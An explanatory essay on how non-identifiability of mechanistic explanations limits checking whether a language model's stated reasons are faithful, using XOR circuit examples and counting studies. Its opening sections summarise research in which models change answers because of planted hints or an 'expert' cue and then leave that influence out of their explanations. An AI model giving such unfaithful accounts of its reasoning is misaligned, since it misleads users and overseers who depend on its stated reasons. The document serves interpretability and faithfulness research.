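# Non-identifiability of mechanistic explanations as a limit on checking a model's stated reasons

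## Stated reasons, circuits and identifiability

A language model can give an explanation of its own answer. This explanation is the model's *stated reason*, and it is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the answer. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out, could provide an independent check by finding the cause in the computation and comparing it with the stated reason. This check is limited by non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can pass the same tests. When that happens, the internal evidence is not enough to choose among them.

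Suppose a multiple-choice question begins with the added sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)," and X is wrong. The model answers X anyway, and when the user asks why, it writes a paragraph about the subject matter without mentioning the expert. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests this case in an experiment that a later section describes. Each question ran once with the sentence and once without it, and the comparison shows that the sentence changes answers.

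### What a transcript leaves open

The transcript shows that the explanation omits the expert, but why it does so is harder to tell. The computation behind the explanation may have started from the question and the letter X and assembled a plausible case for X without using the cue. Or it may have used the cue, which steered it towards arguments for X, even though the explanation never mentioned the expert. Both accounts predict the same text, and Eftekharizadeh argues that reading more transcripts of this kind cannot distinguish them.

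Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, asked 11 models directly whether they had noticed hints. The models had mentioned a planted hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but 99.4% of replies to the follow-up question confirmed noticing one. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the hint was still in the conversation at the follow-up. A model could have answered "yes" by rereading the question, regardless of whether it had noticed the hint when it first answered. Reports of hints are also easy to elicit. When instructed to report any hints, the models did so in every trial of the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 control trials that contained none.

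In the expert case the explanation is *post hoc*, meaning that the model produces it after the answer, in a separate computation that takes the answer as part of its input. A *chain of thought*, by contrast, is the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Each word becomes input to the steps that follow, so the text can help cause the answer, and researchers can test whether it does by editing the text. Lanham and colleagues truncated the reasoning of Claude models and inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task. A post hoc explanation comes too late to have affected the answer. It can be connected to the real cause only through information that shaped the answer and that the model uses again when it explains itself.

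Chains of thought leave out influences too. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard way of showing this. The experimenter plants a cue that favours a particular answer, checks whether the model's answer changes, and then looks for the cue in the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used this method on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which have downloadable weights and are trained to write long chains of thought. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option, which gave 10,276 cases across the five kinds of hint that consist of text. Another language model judged that the chain of thought relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases and left out its influence in the other 30.3%.

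The figure was 53.9% for the hint nearest to the expert case, an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor. It depends heavily on the judge, though. A second procedure accepted any keyword match, such as a phrase about what the professor believes, and used judge models only for the remaining texts. It put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%. The gap between 53.9% and 97.3% most likely arises because the models nearly always mention the professor but much less often present the opinion as a reason for the answer.

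Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, deliberately separate the two. They planted signs of a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, and counted a chain of thought only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. In all 15 models they tested, chains of thought recorded such decisions less often when the preference appeared in a tool's output than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The rate at which models omit influences therefore depends on the criterion used and on how the influence reaches the model.

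How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on which part of the output one reads. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compared the text of one model, Qwen3-8B, with a probe of its internals. In cases where the probe indicated that a hint drove the answer, the full output, including the chain of thought, acknowledged the hint 90.9–93.3% of the time, while the final answer alone did so only 24.4–40.9% of the time. The higher range is somewhat inflated because the judge also accepted texts that discussed the hint without treating it as decisive.

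In these studies, the experimenters can score the model's explanation because they planted the influence themselves. With an ordinary question, nobody knows the cause of the answer beforehand, so researchers must find it before they can compare the stated reason with it. They hope to do this by examining the network's internals, and to learn in the same way whether a cue that the explanation doesn't mention influenced the answer or played no part.

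### Circuits, algorithms and the map between them

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already have every low-level causal fact about a neural network, in the form of its weights and activations. Researchers can measure and change each of these exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But these facts are not intelligible on their own. A *mechanistic explanation* is meant to make them intelligible by giving an algorithm simple enough for people to follow (the "what") and the place in the network where it runs (the "where").

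The usual term for the place is a *circuit*: a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to produce the behaviour in question. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require only that it contain at least one path from inputs to outputs. To test a circuit, one removes everything else, runs what remains and compares its outputs with those of the full network. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

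$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S(x)* is the circuit's output on input *x*, *g(x)* is the full network's output, and the bracket is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a small network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A circuit that matches the network on three of the four possible inputs has an error of 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. The error measures agreement with the network, not correctness, so a circuit that matches the network on every input, mistakes included, has an error of zero. A low error also does not establish what the neurons in the circuit compute.

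This requires an algorithm and a rule connecting it to the activations. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small puzzle. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is True if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, that record whether its shapes match. The output is True when the two variables have the same value.

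The network in the example receives the four shapes as eight numbers and passes them through layers of eight neurons. An *alignment map* translates its activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Four neurons of the first hidden layer stand for "first pair alike" and the other four for "second pair alike", and a rule lists which activation patterns count as True and which as False. The map assigns no variable to neurons in later hidden layers. An alignment map can also assign a variable to a direction in the space of activations, so that many neurons carry a part of it. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, finds such directions by gradient descent.

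So far this is only a proposed translation. An *interchange intervention* tests it by replacing some of the network's activations on one input with those it has on another. Suppose the base input is (triangle, triangle), (triangle, square). The first pair is alike and the second is not, so the output is False. Suppose the source input is (square, triangle), (triangle, triangle), where the first pair is not alike. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes the value of "first pair alike" from the source, the values for both pairs are False, so they agree and the output changes to True. The experimenter then runs the network on the source input, copies the activations of the four neurons assigned to the first pair, pastes them into the run on the base input, and checks whether the network's output also changes to True.

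*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of such interventions on which network and algorithm agree. For one variable of the algorithm,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s} \mathbb{1}[A(b,s) = N(b,s)]$$

where *b* runs over all base inputs and *s* over all source inputs, *A(b,s)* is the algorithm's output on *b* with the variable set to its value on *s*, and *N(b,s)* is the network's output after the matching swap of activations. With three shapes in four positions there are 81 inputs and hence 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable. In large models researchers draw a sample. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the comparison only shows whether the algorithm gives the same output as the network. Whatever IIA reveals about the inside comes from the other pairs.

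The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the two respond alike to all matching interventions under an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of their example network by hand so that this relation holds exactly. Their definition is stricter than a perfect IIA score in that it requires agreement on all the algorithm's variables after an intervention, not only on the outputs. They treat IIA as a measure of how closely a network approximates the exact relation.

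### Two orders of search

Researchers cannot try every algorithm in every part of a large network, so they fix one half of the explanation first. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two orders. In the one they call "where-then-what", the circuit comes first. There are far too many possible circuits to list, so the usual methods estimate how much each component contributes to the output and keep those that matter. Researchers then ask what these components compute, for instance by collecting the inputs that activate each one most strongly. An interpretation passes if it is consistent, meaning that letting the network take a step and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then letting the algorithm take the step.

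The other order, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm, such as the two comparisons of shapes, and searches the activations for a place where its variables might be. IIA measures the fit. There is no systematic method for choosing candidates, and a high score for one doesn't show how well an untried candidate would have scored.

In a circuit-first study of the silent explanation, researchers would look for components that carry the effect of the expert's verdict while the model writes its account. In an algorithm-first study, they would test which of two small algorithms fits the activations, one in which the explanation depends on the expert's verdict and one in which it depends only on the question and the chosen letter. Neither approach guarantees a unique result. In the circuit-first study, several circuits may have equally low error, and any one of them may have several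 consistent interpretations. In the algorithm-first study, several algorithms may align with the network, and one algorithm may align with it in several places.

### When the data single out an answer

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data, together with fixed assumptions, determine a unique value for it. Méloux and colleagues borrow this idea, citing a 1971 paper by the econometrician Thomas Rothenberg, and apply it to explanations.

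Suppose a process multiplies its input *x* by the sum of two unknown numbers, so that *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x*, and an observer sees only *x* and *y*. If an input of 1 gives an output of 10, the observer learns that *a* + *b* = 10, but *a* and *b* could be 7 and 3, or 2 and 8. More observations of *x* and *y* will not help, because every pair that sums to 10 predicts the same outputs. These pairs form the *identified set*, the set of candidates that meet the chosen criteria on the available evidence. A new kind of measurement could shrink this set. For example, if the observer also learns that *a* − *b* = 4, only *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 remain. A new assumption, such as that the two numbers are equal, would also shrink it, but the result is then only as reliable as the assumption.

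The sum, however, is identifiable from the start because it is the same for every member of the set. The observer can therefore be sure of *a* + *b* while knowing nothing about *a* alone. Whether something is identifiable always depends on the question and the available data.

For mechanistic explanations, the criteria are those just described, such as zero circuit error or an IIA of 1, and the identified set contains every combination of algorithm and location that meets them. A set with many members is not necessarily a problem, because two descriptions of a network can differ when one is coarser than the other. For example, "It checks whether the two pairs of shapes have the same relation" leaves out the intermediate variables of the algorithm above, but both descriptions can be true. Different explanations may also answer different questions about the same network.

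Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations *incompatible* only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The shapes puzzle can illustrate the case of different algorithms. Another algorithm could compute whether both pairs are alike and whether both are unlike, and give True if either holds. It produces the same output as the original algorithm on all 81 inputs, but it has different intermediate variables and behaves differently under intervention. Both of its variables are False on the base and source inputs used earlier, so exchanging either one leaves the output at False, whereas exchanging "first pair alike" in the original algorithm changed the output to True.

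Both algorithms can pass an interchange intervention test because each has its own alignment map, and the maps may point to different neurons or directions. The experimenter then swaps different activations to test each one. Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations with perfect scores in networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidates.

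## When several explanations fit, is the stated reason left open?

If several incompatible explanations of a network all pass the tests, it may seem that researchers can never check its stated reasons against its internals. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Several incompatible mechanistic explanations of a behaviour meet the chosen criteria.
2. The stated reason is true under some of these explanations and false under others.
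3. The criteria therefore leave open whether the stated reason is true.

The argument is valid, but several explanations can fit without differing on whether the stated reason is true. For instance, two explanations may place the same algorithm in different neurons. They are incompatible in the sense defined above, but a reason given in plain English rarely mentions neurons, so it will be true under both or false under both.

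Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations in small networks but do not discuss stated reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats explanations of networks as statistical estimates, comes closer, remarking once that many plausible stories can rationalise the same behaviour after the fact. Eftekharizadeh applies a similar argument to stated reasons, but compares the two accounts of how the silent explanation arose rather than two algorithms for the answer. Extending the argument from rival algorithms to stated reasons is an inference from this work, as is the test that follows.

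### Checking every member of the identified set

One can check a stated reason against each explanation in the identified set. If the reason is true under every explanation, the evidence *confirms* it, and if it is false under every explanation, the evidence *refutes* it. The reason is *undecided* only if the explanations disagree about it.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) shows all three verdicts. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If the shopper bought at least one of each, there are four possible purchases: one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. None of these includes six oranges, so the evidence refutes the claim that the shopper bought six. All four include an even number of apples, so the evidence confirms that the number was even. But it leaves open whether the shopper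 bought more apples than oranges, which is true of the first three purchases and false of the fourth.

Statisticians use the term *partial identification* when data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of values instead of a single one. Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer a survey question and 60 of them say yes. The other 20 might have said anything, so the share of yes among all 100 is between 60% and 80%. This establishes a majority for yes, but not that the share exceeds 70%. Assuming that the missing people resemble the others gives 75%, though nothing in the answers supports that assumption.

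Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to interpretability in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their definition of identifiability covers quantities like the sum *a* + *b* in the earlier example, which has the same value under all the hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. For a stated reason, the quantity is whether the reason is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report the whole set of equally good explanations instead of one arbitrary member.

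The test requires at least one explanation that passes. If none does, every claim is trivially true under all passing explanations, so the result is meaningless. Confirming a reason also requires the complete set of passing explanations, whereas two that conflict about it are enough to show that it is undecided. Nobody can list every explanation of a large network, so it is much easier to show that a reason is undecided than to confirm it, unless a researcher can prove something about the unlisted explanations. A later section describes attempts to certify individual claims in this way.

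*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when at least one candidate explanation answers every question about the network exactly, adding questions can remove explanations from the set that fits but never add any. A confirmed reason therefore stays confirmed under further tests, and only undecided reasons can change status. Admitting new kinds of candidates can add explanations to the set, which can leave a confirmed reason undecided. For example, a reason that is true under every Boolean formula that fits might be false under an algorithm that counts and also fits.

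### Four reasons for one XOR output

Imagine a network that computes XOR and can say in English how it reached its output. This is only an illustration, since the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied do not produce text. Two algorithms are candidates. The *both-on* algorithm, (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), checks whether at least one input is on and excludes the case where both are. The *one-alone* algorithm, (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), checks whether A is on alone and whether B is on alone. Their intermediate gates take these values:

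| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | Output of both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that both algorithms align perfectly with the network and that no other algorithm does. Méloux and colleagues did find a perfect alignment for the both-on algorithm in one trained network. The alignment for the one-alone algorithm is an assumption of the example. Four possible stated reasons then fare as follows:

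| Stated reason | Both-on algorithm | One-alone algorithm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I used both inputs" | true | true | confirmed |
| "I used only the first" | false | false | refuted |
| "I checked whether both were on" | true | false | undecided |
| "I checked whether exactly the first was on" | false | true | undecided |

The network's outputs are enough to judge the claims about which inputs it used. Changing A alone always changes the output, and so does changing B alone, which means the network must use both. The outputs can't settle the claims about what it checked, because the two algorithms give the same output in every row. Srinivas makes a similar point about whole models in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*: training rewards correct outputs, and very different internals can produce the same ones.

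Internal evidence can help check these claims by ruling out one of the algorithms. If a thorough search finds neurons that play the role of A AND B but none that play the role of A AND NOT B, only the both-on algorithm is left. The evidence then confirms "I checked whether both were on" and refutes "I checked whether exactly the first was on". The two reasons stay undecided only if the search rules out neither algorithm.

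Méloux and colleagues give enough detail to carry out the test on one real circuit, listing all 24 ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that satisfy their consistency criterion. In all 24, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes NAND, which is off only when both inputs are on, and the other computes NOR, which is on only when both inputs are off. Neither gate alone is enough to compute XOR, so the output has to depend on both. If a gate and its negation count as the same check, "I checked whether both were on" is true under all 24 readings.

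"I checked whether exactly the first was on" is false under all of them. NAND and NOR treat the two inputs alike, so no gate that receives only their values can distinguish A alone from B alone. The 24 explanations are incompatible, because half assign NAND to one neuron and half to the other, and even those with NAND in the same place assign different gates to the later neurons. But each stated reason has the same truth value under all of them. Méloux and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it covers only one circuit. The network contains many others, and if an explanation of one of them included a gate for A AND NOT B, both reasons would be undecided again.

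### Turning an English reason into a variable

So far, each stated reason has had an obvious counterpart among the gates. Now suppose the network counts how many inputs are on and outputs 1 when the count is exactly 1. The claim that it checked whether both inputs were on is false if that requires a separate yes-or-no variable for the question. The claim is true if it only requires a variable that distinguishes this case from the others and affects the output, because the count is 2 only when both inputs are on. Even though we know the algorithm fully, we can't tell whether the stated reason is true until we decide what it means.

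The real circuit has the same ambiguity. In its first hidden layer, one neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are on, highest when neither is, and in between when only one is. The neuron is a NAND gate if activations above −0.003 count as "on", and a NOR gate if the boundary is 0.321 instead. One could equally say that the neuron counts how many inputs are off.

A stated reason is therefore safely confirmed only if it is true under every explanation that fits and every reasonable reading of the sentence. Instead of testing every reading, researchers can choose one before they look inside the network, as long as they report the choice.

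The gap between a stated reason and what is measured is wider for language models. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the quantity a claim is about from the quantity a method recovers. A stated reason concerns one answer, for example why the model chose X on this question, while circuit error and IIA are averages over many inputs. A score of 0.9 can therefore occur despite a complete mismatch on the question the user asked about.

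Researchers' descriptions of networks have the same problem. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This result depends on their judgments about what verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" normally imply, and other readers might judge differently.

To establish whether a stated reason is faithful, one has to compare it with the cause of the answer, because a justification can make sense of an answer without having helped produce it. In the expert case, the paragraph about the subject matter may contain good arguments for X even if the model would have chosen another option without the expert. One could object that stated reasons should not be translated into mechanisms at all. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people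 who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make the answer make sense, rather than a trace of activations. This is a fair account of many conversations, and a model can meet such a request well without any access to its own workings, but doing so does not show that the reasons it gives are faithful.

### When the search begins with the stated reason

Algorithm-first searches need a candidate algorithm, and the model's stated reason is a natural source. A researcher reads "I checked whether both were on", writes down the both-on algorithm, finds neurons that match it perfectly and concludes that the internals support the reason. In the XOR example, a colleague who began with "I checked whether exactly the first was on" would also find a perfect match in the same network. Each has found one member of the identified set, which shows that the evidence is compatible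 with the reason they started from but doesn't confirm it.

The danger is greater when the alignment map is flexible, because a search with no restrictions on the map can match almost any algorithm to a network, as a later section explains. The obvious remedy is to search for rival algorithms too, using the same kind of map and the same effort. A researcher who tests only a short list of candidates is in effect assuming that the true one is on it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report such restrictions as assumptions rather than findings.

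It also recommends running the same search on networks that cannot contain the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper reports a similar case with BERT, an older language model. It used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A probe is a weaker test than an interchange intervention, but the comparison is useful for both, because a match is little evidence of a mechanism if a random network also produces one.

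Eftekharizadeh guards against a related bias, that of trying sites and methods until one gives a favourable result. The experiment uses measurements, controls and decision rules fixed in advance, and the final test data are analysed only once. A site in the network is never chosen because an intervention worked there. If the test fails, the verdict is only "not established", because the influence might run through another part of the network or take a form the method cannot detect.

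A failed match is also hard to interpret because, when an interchange intervention does not have the predicted effect, the algorithm, the alignment map or the choice of neurons may be wrong. If the search began with a stated reason, that reason may also have been badly translated into an algorithm. Philosophers call this problem *holist underdetermination*. As *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis makes predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether to give up the hypothesis or one of those assumptions.

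### Underdetermination in the philosophy of science

*Contrastive underdetermination* is closer to the argument about stated reasons. It means that the evidence for a theory may support a rival theory equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Philosophers have argued for decades about how common such cases are and what follows from them.

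In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) rejects the general thesis that all evidence underdetermines every theory, calling it little more than speculation based on an impoverished account of induction. Schüler and Severo, in *Four Theses of Underdetermination of Theories by Observational Evidence*, distinguish several versions of the thesis. They consider the strongest versions conjectures. They find the weaker ones more plausible, but don't think these have large consequences, such as requiring us to give up scientific realism.

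The charge of speculation does not apply to the small networks, because Méloux and colleagues produced the rival explanations. The charge is stronger against the claim that their result proves every explanation of a large language model must have equally good rivals. Norton's complaint about induction is also relevant, because two explanations that both have an IIA of 1 are tied only on that measure. Other evidence may still favour one of them, such as how the network behaves on new inputs or how it developed during training.

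Networks also differ from the usual cases of underdetermination because their workings are accessible, down to every weight. The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, describes contrastive underdetermination as a challenge about the "otherwise inaccessible workings of nature" behind the phenomena. For a network, the open question is which simpler algorithm describes the network's workings, and researchers who disagree about that can always intervene on the network again.

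### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers accept that there are many explanations but deny that this is a problem. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues illustrate the view with a dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics showed that intervening on the directions this method finds can activate dormant pathways, which the network does not otherwise use, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network's behaviour.

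This reply is good enough for many purposes. Anyone who only needs the output of the XOR network can use either algorithm. But a stated reason is a claim about how the model reached its answer, and intervening on a dormant pathway can control an answer that the pathway didn't produce. So an explanation could meet the pragmatic standard and still lead someone to misjudge whether a stated reason is true.

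Joshi and colleagues add that practical success does not remove the need for identification. If an explanation works on a set of test tasks, one can rely on it elsewhere only if those tests rule out rival explanations that would fail there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to pragmatism and holds that people may choose what they want explained and in what form. It also holds that once they have chosen, which explanation fits best is an objective question that may not have a unique answer.

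Pluralists hold that several explanations can be true together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it.

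Descriptions can also be coarser or finer, as in the shapes puzzle, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that a circuit cannot have a unique interpretation. Even the complete circuit is an interpretation of itself, though a useless one.

Differences in detail do not explain the XOR case, since both algorithms consist of gates at the same level. Pluralists have a better argument there, which is that each algorithm may describe only part of the computation. "I checked whether both were on" is false under the one-alone algorithm only if that algorithm includes every intermediate step that matters. If it doesn't, the network might run both algorithms side by side in different neurons, in which case both reasons would be true.

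Researchers can test whether the stated reason is left open. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) defends a "constrained pluralism" about theories that link one level of description to another. Several such theories can be accepted together if the lower level leaves the choice between them open and each theory is complete. Predicting well is not enough. The paper criticises the philosopher Hasok Chang for accepting any useful framework, because a useful framework can still have unnoticed gaps. Applied to stated reasons, two explanations can be accepted together only after someone has checked that neither omits a step on which the reason depends.

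A more radical position is that there is no fact of the matter beyond what the admissible explanations share. Joshi and colleagues give it a basis in structuralism, the view that science gives us knowledge of relations but not of the things related. They compare rival representations to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry. If the two XOR algorithms are like this, it makes no sense to ask which one the network really ran, and a stated reason that the admissible explanations leave undecided is neither faithful nor unfaithful.

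This may be right for explanations that agree under every possible intervention, but agreement under the interventions tried so far isn't enough. Joshi and colleagues themselves give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives another example, a small network that copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs A OR B. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the network perfectly. Preferring small circuits doesn't help to choose between A and B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Circuit error alone therefore can't determine whether the stated reason "only A mattered" is true, and one might conclude that there is no fact about it.

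An intervention distinguishes between the circuits. If the experimenter sets B to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. The same test on A rules out the circuit with only B. Only the circuit with both neurons remains, so the claim "only A mattered" is false.

The no-fact position is more convincing for the neuron that one can read as NAND, NOR or a count. All three readings describe the same three activation levels, and someone who knows these levels and their effects on the rest of the network has nothing more to discover. If the truth of a stated reason depends on which of the three words one prefers, another experiment will not settle it.

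## Counting valid explanations in small networks

To count the explanations that fit a network, one has to list every candidate and test each one. Méloux and colleagues did this with multilayer perceptrons trained on logic gates such as XOR. A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

A search in a large model returns one circuit or one alignment, and nobody knows how many others would have passed the same test. In a tiny network, one can try them all. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. A circuit either keeps or drops each connection, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 candidates, which a computer can easily test. With five neurons in each hidden layer, there would be 40 connections and more than a trillion candidates.

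The task is just as small. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, which give 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so circuit error and interchange intervention accuracy can both be calculated exactly.

### How the searches work

The circuit-first search tries every part of the network that still connects the inputs to the output and keeps those with zero circuit error.

An interpretation of a circuit sets a cut-off for each neuron. On each of the four inputs, a neuron counts as "on" if its activation is above its cut-off and "off" otherwise, so it can be read as a logic gate acting on the neurons that feed it. An interpretation fails the consistency test if two inputs produce the same on/off values in all the neurons that feed a certain neuron, but that neuron is on for one input and off for the other, because a logic gate can't give different outputs for the same incoming values.

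The algorithm-first search starts from formulas that compute XOR. It assigns each intermediate variable of a formula to part of the network, swaps the corresponding activations between every pair of inputs, and keeps the alignment maps with an IIA of 1. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect map often gives another perfect map, which would inflate the total, so Méloux and colleagues counted only *minimal* maps, from which nothing can be dropped.

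### The results for XOR

In one XOR network, the circuit-first search found 85 circuits with zero error. They averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect minimal alignment maps for the same behaviour, although it covered only two algorithms.

Several of these counts are lower bounds. XOR can be computed in more than two ways, for example by counting the inputs that are on, and each additional algorithm might have its own perfect maps. Counting only minimal maps excludes larger ones that also score perfectly. The circuit-first search treats every neuron as an on/off gate, so it misses any explanation in which a neuron takes three or more meaningful values.

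The counts also include near-duplicates, because a connection that makes no difference to the output can be kept or dropped, and either choice gives a circuit with zero error. But some valid circuits differ by more than irrelevant connections. A series of forum posts repeated the circuit search on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. *How far can observation take us* reports that several different sets of neurons reproduced the network perfectly, and that many of these sets did not contain one another. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections did not reliably identify a single circuit, since some circuits had equally few connections, arranged differently.

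### Wider networks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and their training. From the narrowest networks to the widest, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The number of candidates also rises steeply with width, so the share that are valid does not necessarily increase. Even so, an explanation is unique only if no other candidate is valid.

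Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid alignment map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Multiple valid explanations persisted when Méloux and colleagues changed the length of training and the amount of noise.

The number of valid explanations fell when a network had to learn several gates (up to four) at once, but the explanations did not become unique. A plausible reason for the fall is that a neuron the network doesn't need for XOR alone is needed when it must also compute AND, so a circuit can leave out fewer parts.

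The largest network studied classifies images of handwritten digits. It is too big to search completely, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in one part of it. The whole classifier has at least that many, because each of these circuits, combined with the unchanged rest of the network, is also a valid circuit for the whole.

### Different places or different algorithms

These totals mix two kinds of disagreement. Explanations can put the same algorithm in different parts of the network (non-unique location), or they can attribute different algorithms to it (non-unique algorithm). The XOR counts divide up as follows:

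| What Méloux and colleagues counted | Number | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 | Location; the algorithm is not yet specified |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit | 535.8 on average | The gates, the neurons that compute them, or both |
| Perfect minimal alignment maps | 159 | Mostly location, since there are at most two algorithms |

The 159 maps count as 159 rival explanations but represent at most two algorithms. The average of 535.8 can't be broken down this way without examining the individual interpretations.

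Non-unique algorithms matter more for a stated reason, which usually says what the model checked but not which neurons did the checking.

A circuit's location can still matter when circuits differ in the information they carry. In the expert case, one circuit might include a path from the expert's verdict to the answer while another leaves it out. The two circuits then support opposite conclusions about whether the expert influenced the answer, even before anyone interprets their neurons. This can't happen with XOR, because every circuit with zero error has to use both inputs.

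### Two algorithms in the same three neurons

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, gives an example in which only the algorithm is in dispute. It uses an XOR network with hand-set weights and three hidden neurons. Neuron h₁ copies input A, h₂ copies input B, and h₃ is on only when both inputs are on. The output neuron calculates h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ and turns on if the result is above 1/2.

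| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two fictional students interpret these weights. Alice looks at h₁ − h₃, which is 1 only when A is on alone, and h₂ − h₃, which is 1 only when B is on alone. Their sum is what the output neuron calculates, so the output is on when at least one of them is 1. Alice concludes that the network runs the one-alone algorithm.

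Bob looks at 1 − h₃, which is 0 only when both inputs are on, and h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which is 1 when at least one input is on. The sum of these two variables is always 1 more than the value the output neuron calculates, so the output turns on only when the sum is above 3/2, which requires both variables to be 1. Bob concludes that the network runs the both-on algorithm.

The post doesn't run an interchange intervention test, but both readings would pass one. If an experimenter sets both of Alice's variables to 1, which no real input does, the output neuron calculates 2 and turns on, as her algorithm predicts. If the experimenter sets both of Bob's variables to 0, which no real input does either, the neuron calculates −1 and stays off, as his algorithm predicts. The other combinations occur with real inputs and give the right output, so both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy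 (IIA) of 1.

This depends on letting a variable be a sum or difference of neurons. If each variable instead needs its own separate set of whole neurons, Alice's reading fails, because it takes at least two neurons to tell whether only A is on and two more to tell whether only B is on, and there are only three. Bob's reading still works, with h₃ for one variable and the pair h₁ and h₂ for the other. Swapping these neurons gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs of inputs. So if these are the only two candidates, "I checked whether both were on" is undecided under the looser rule and confirmed under the stricter one, for the same network.

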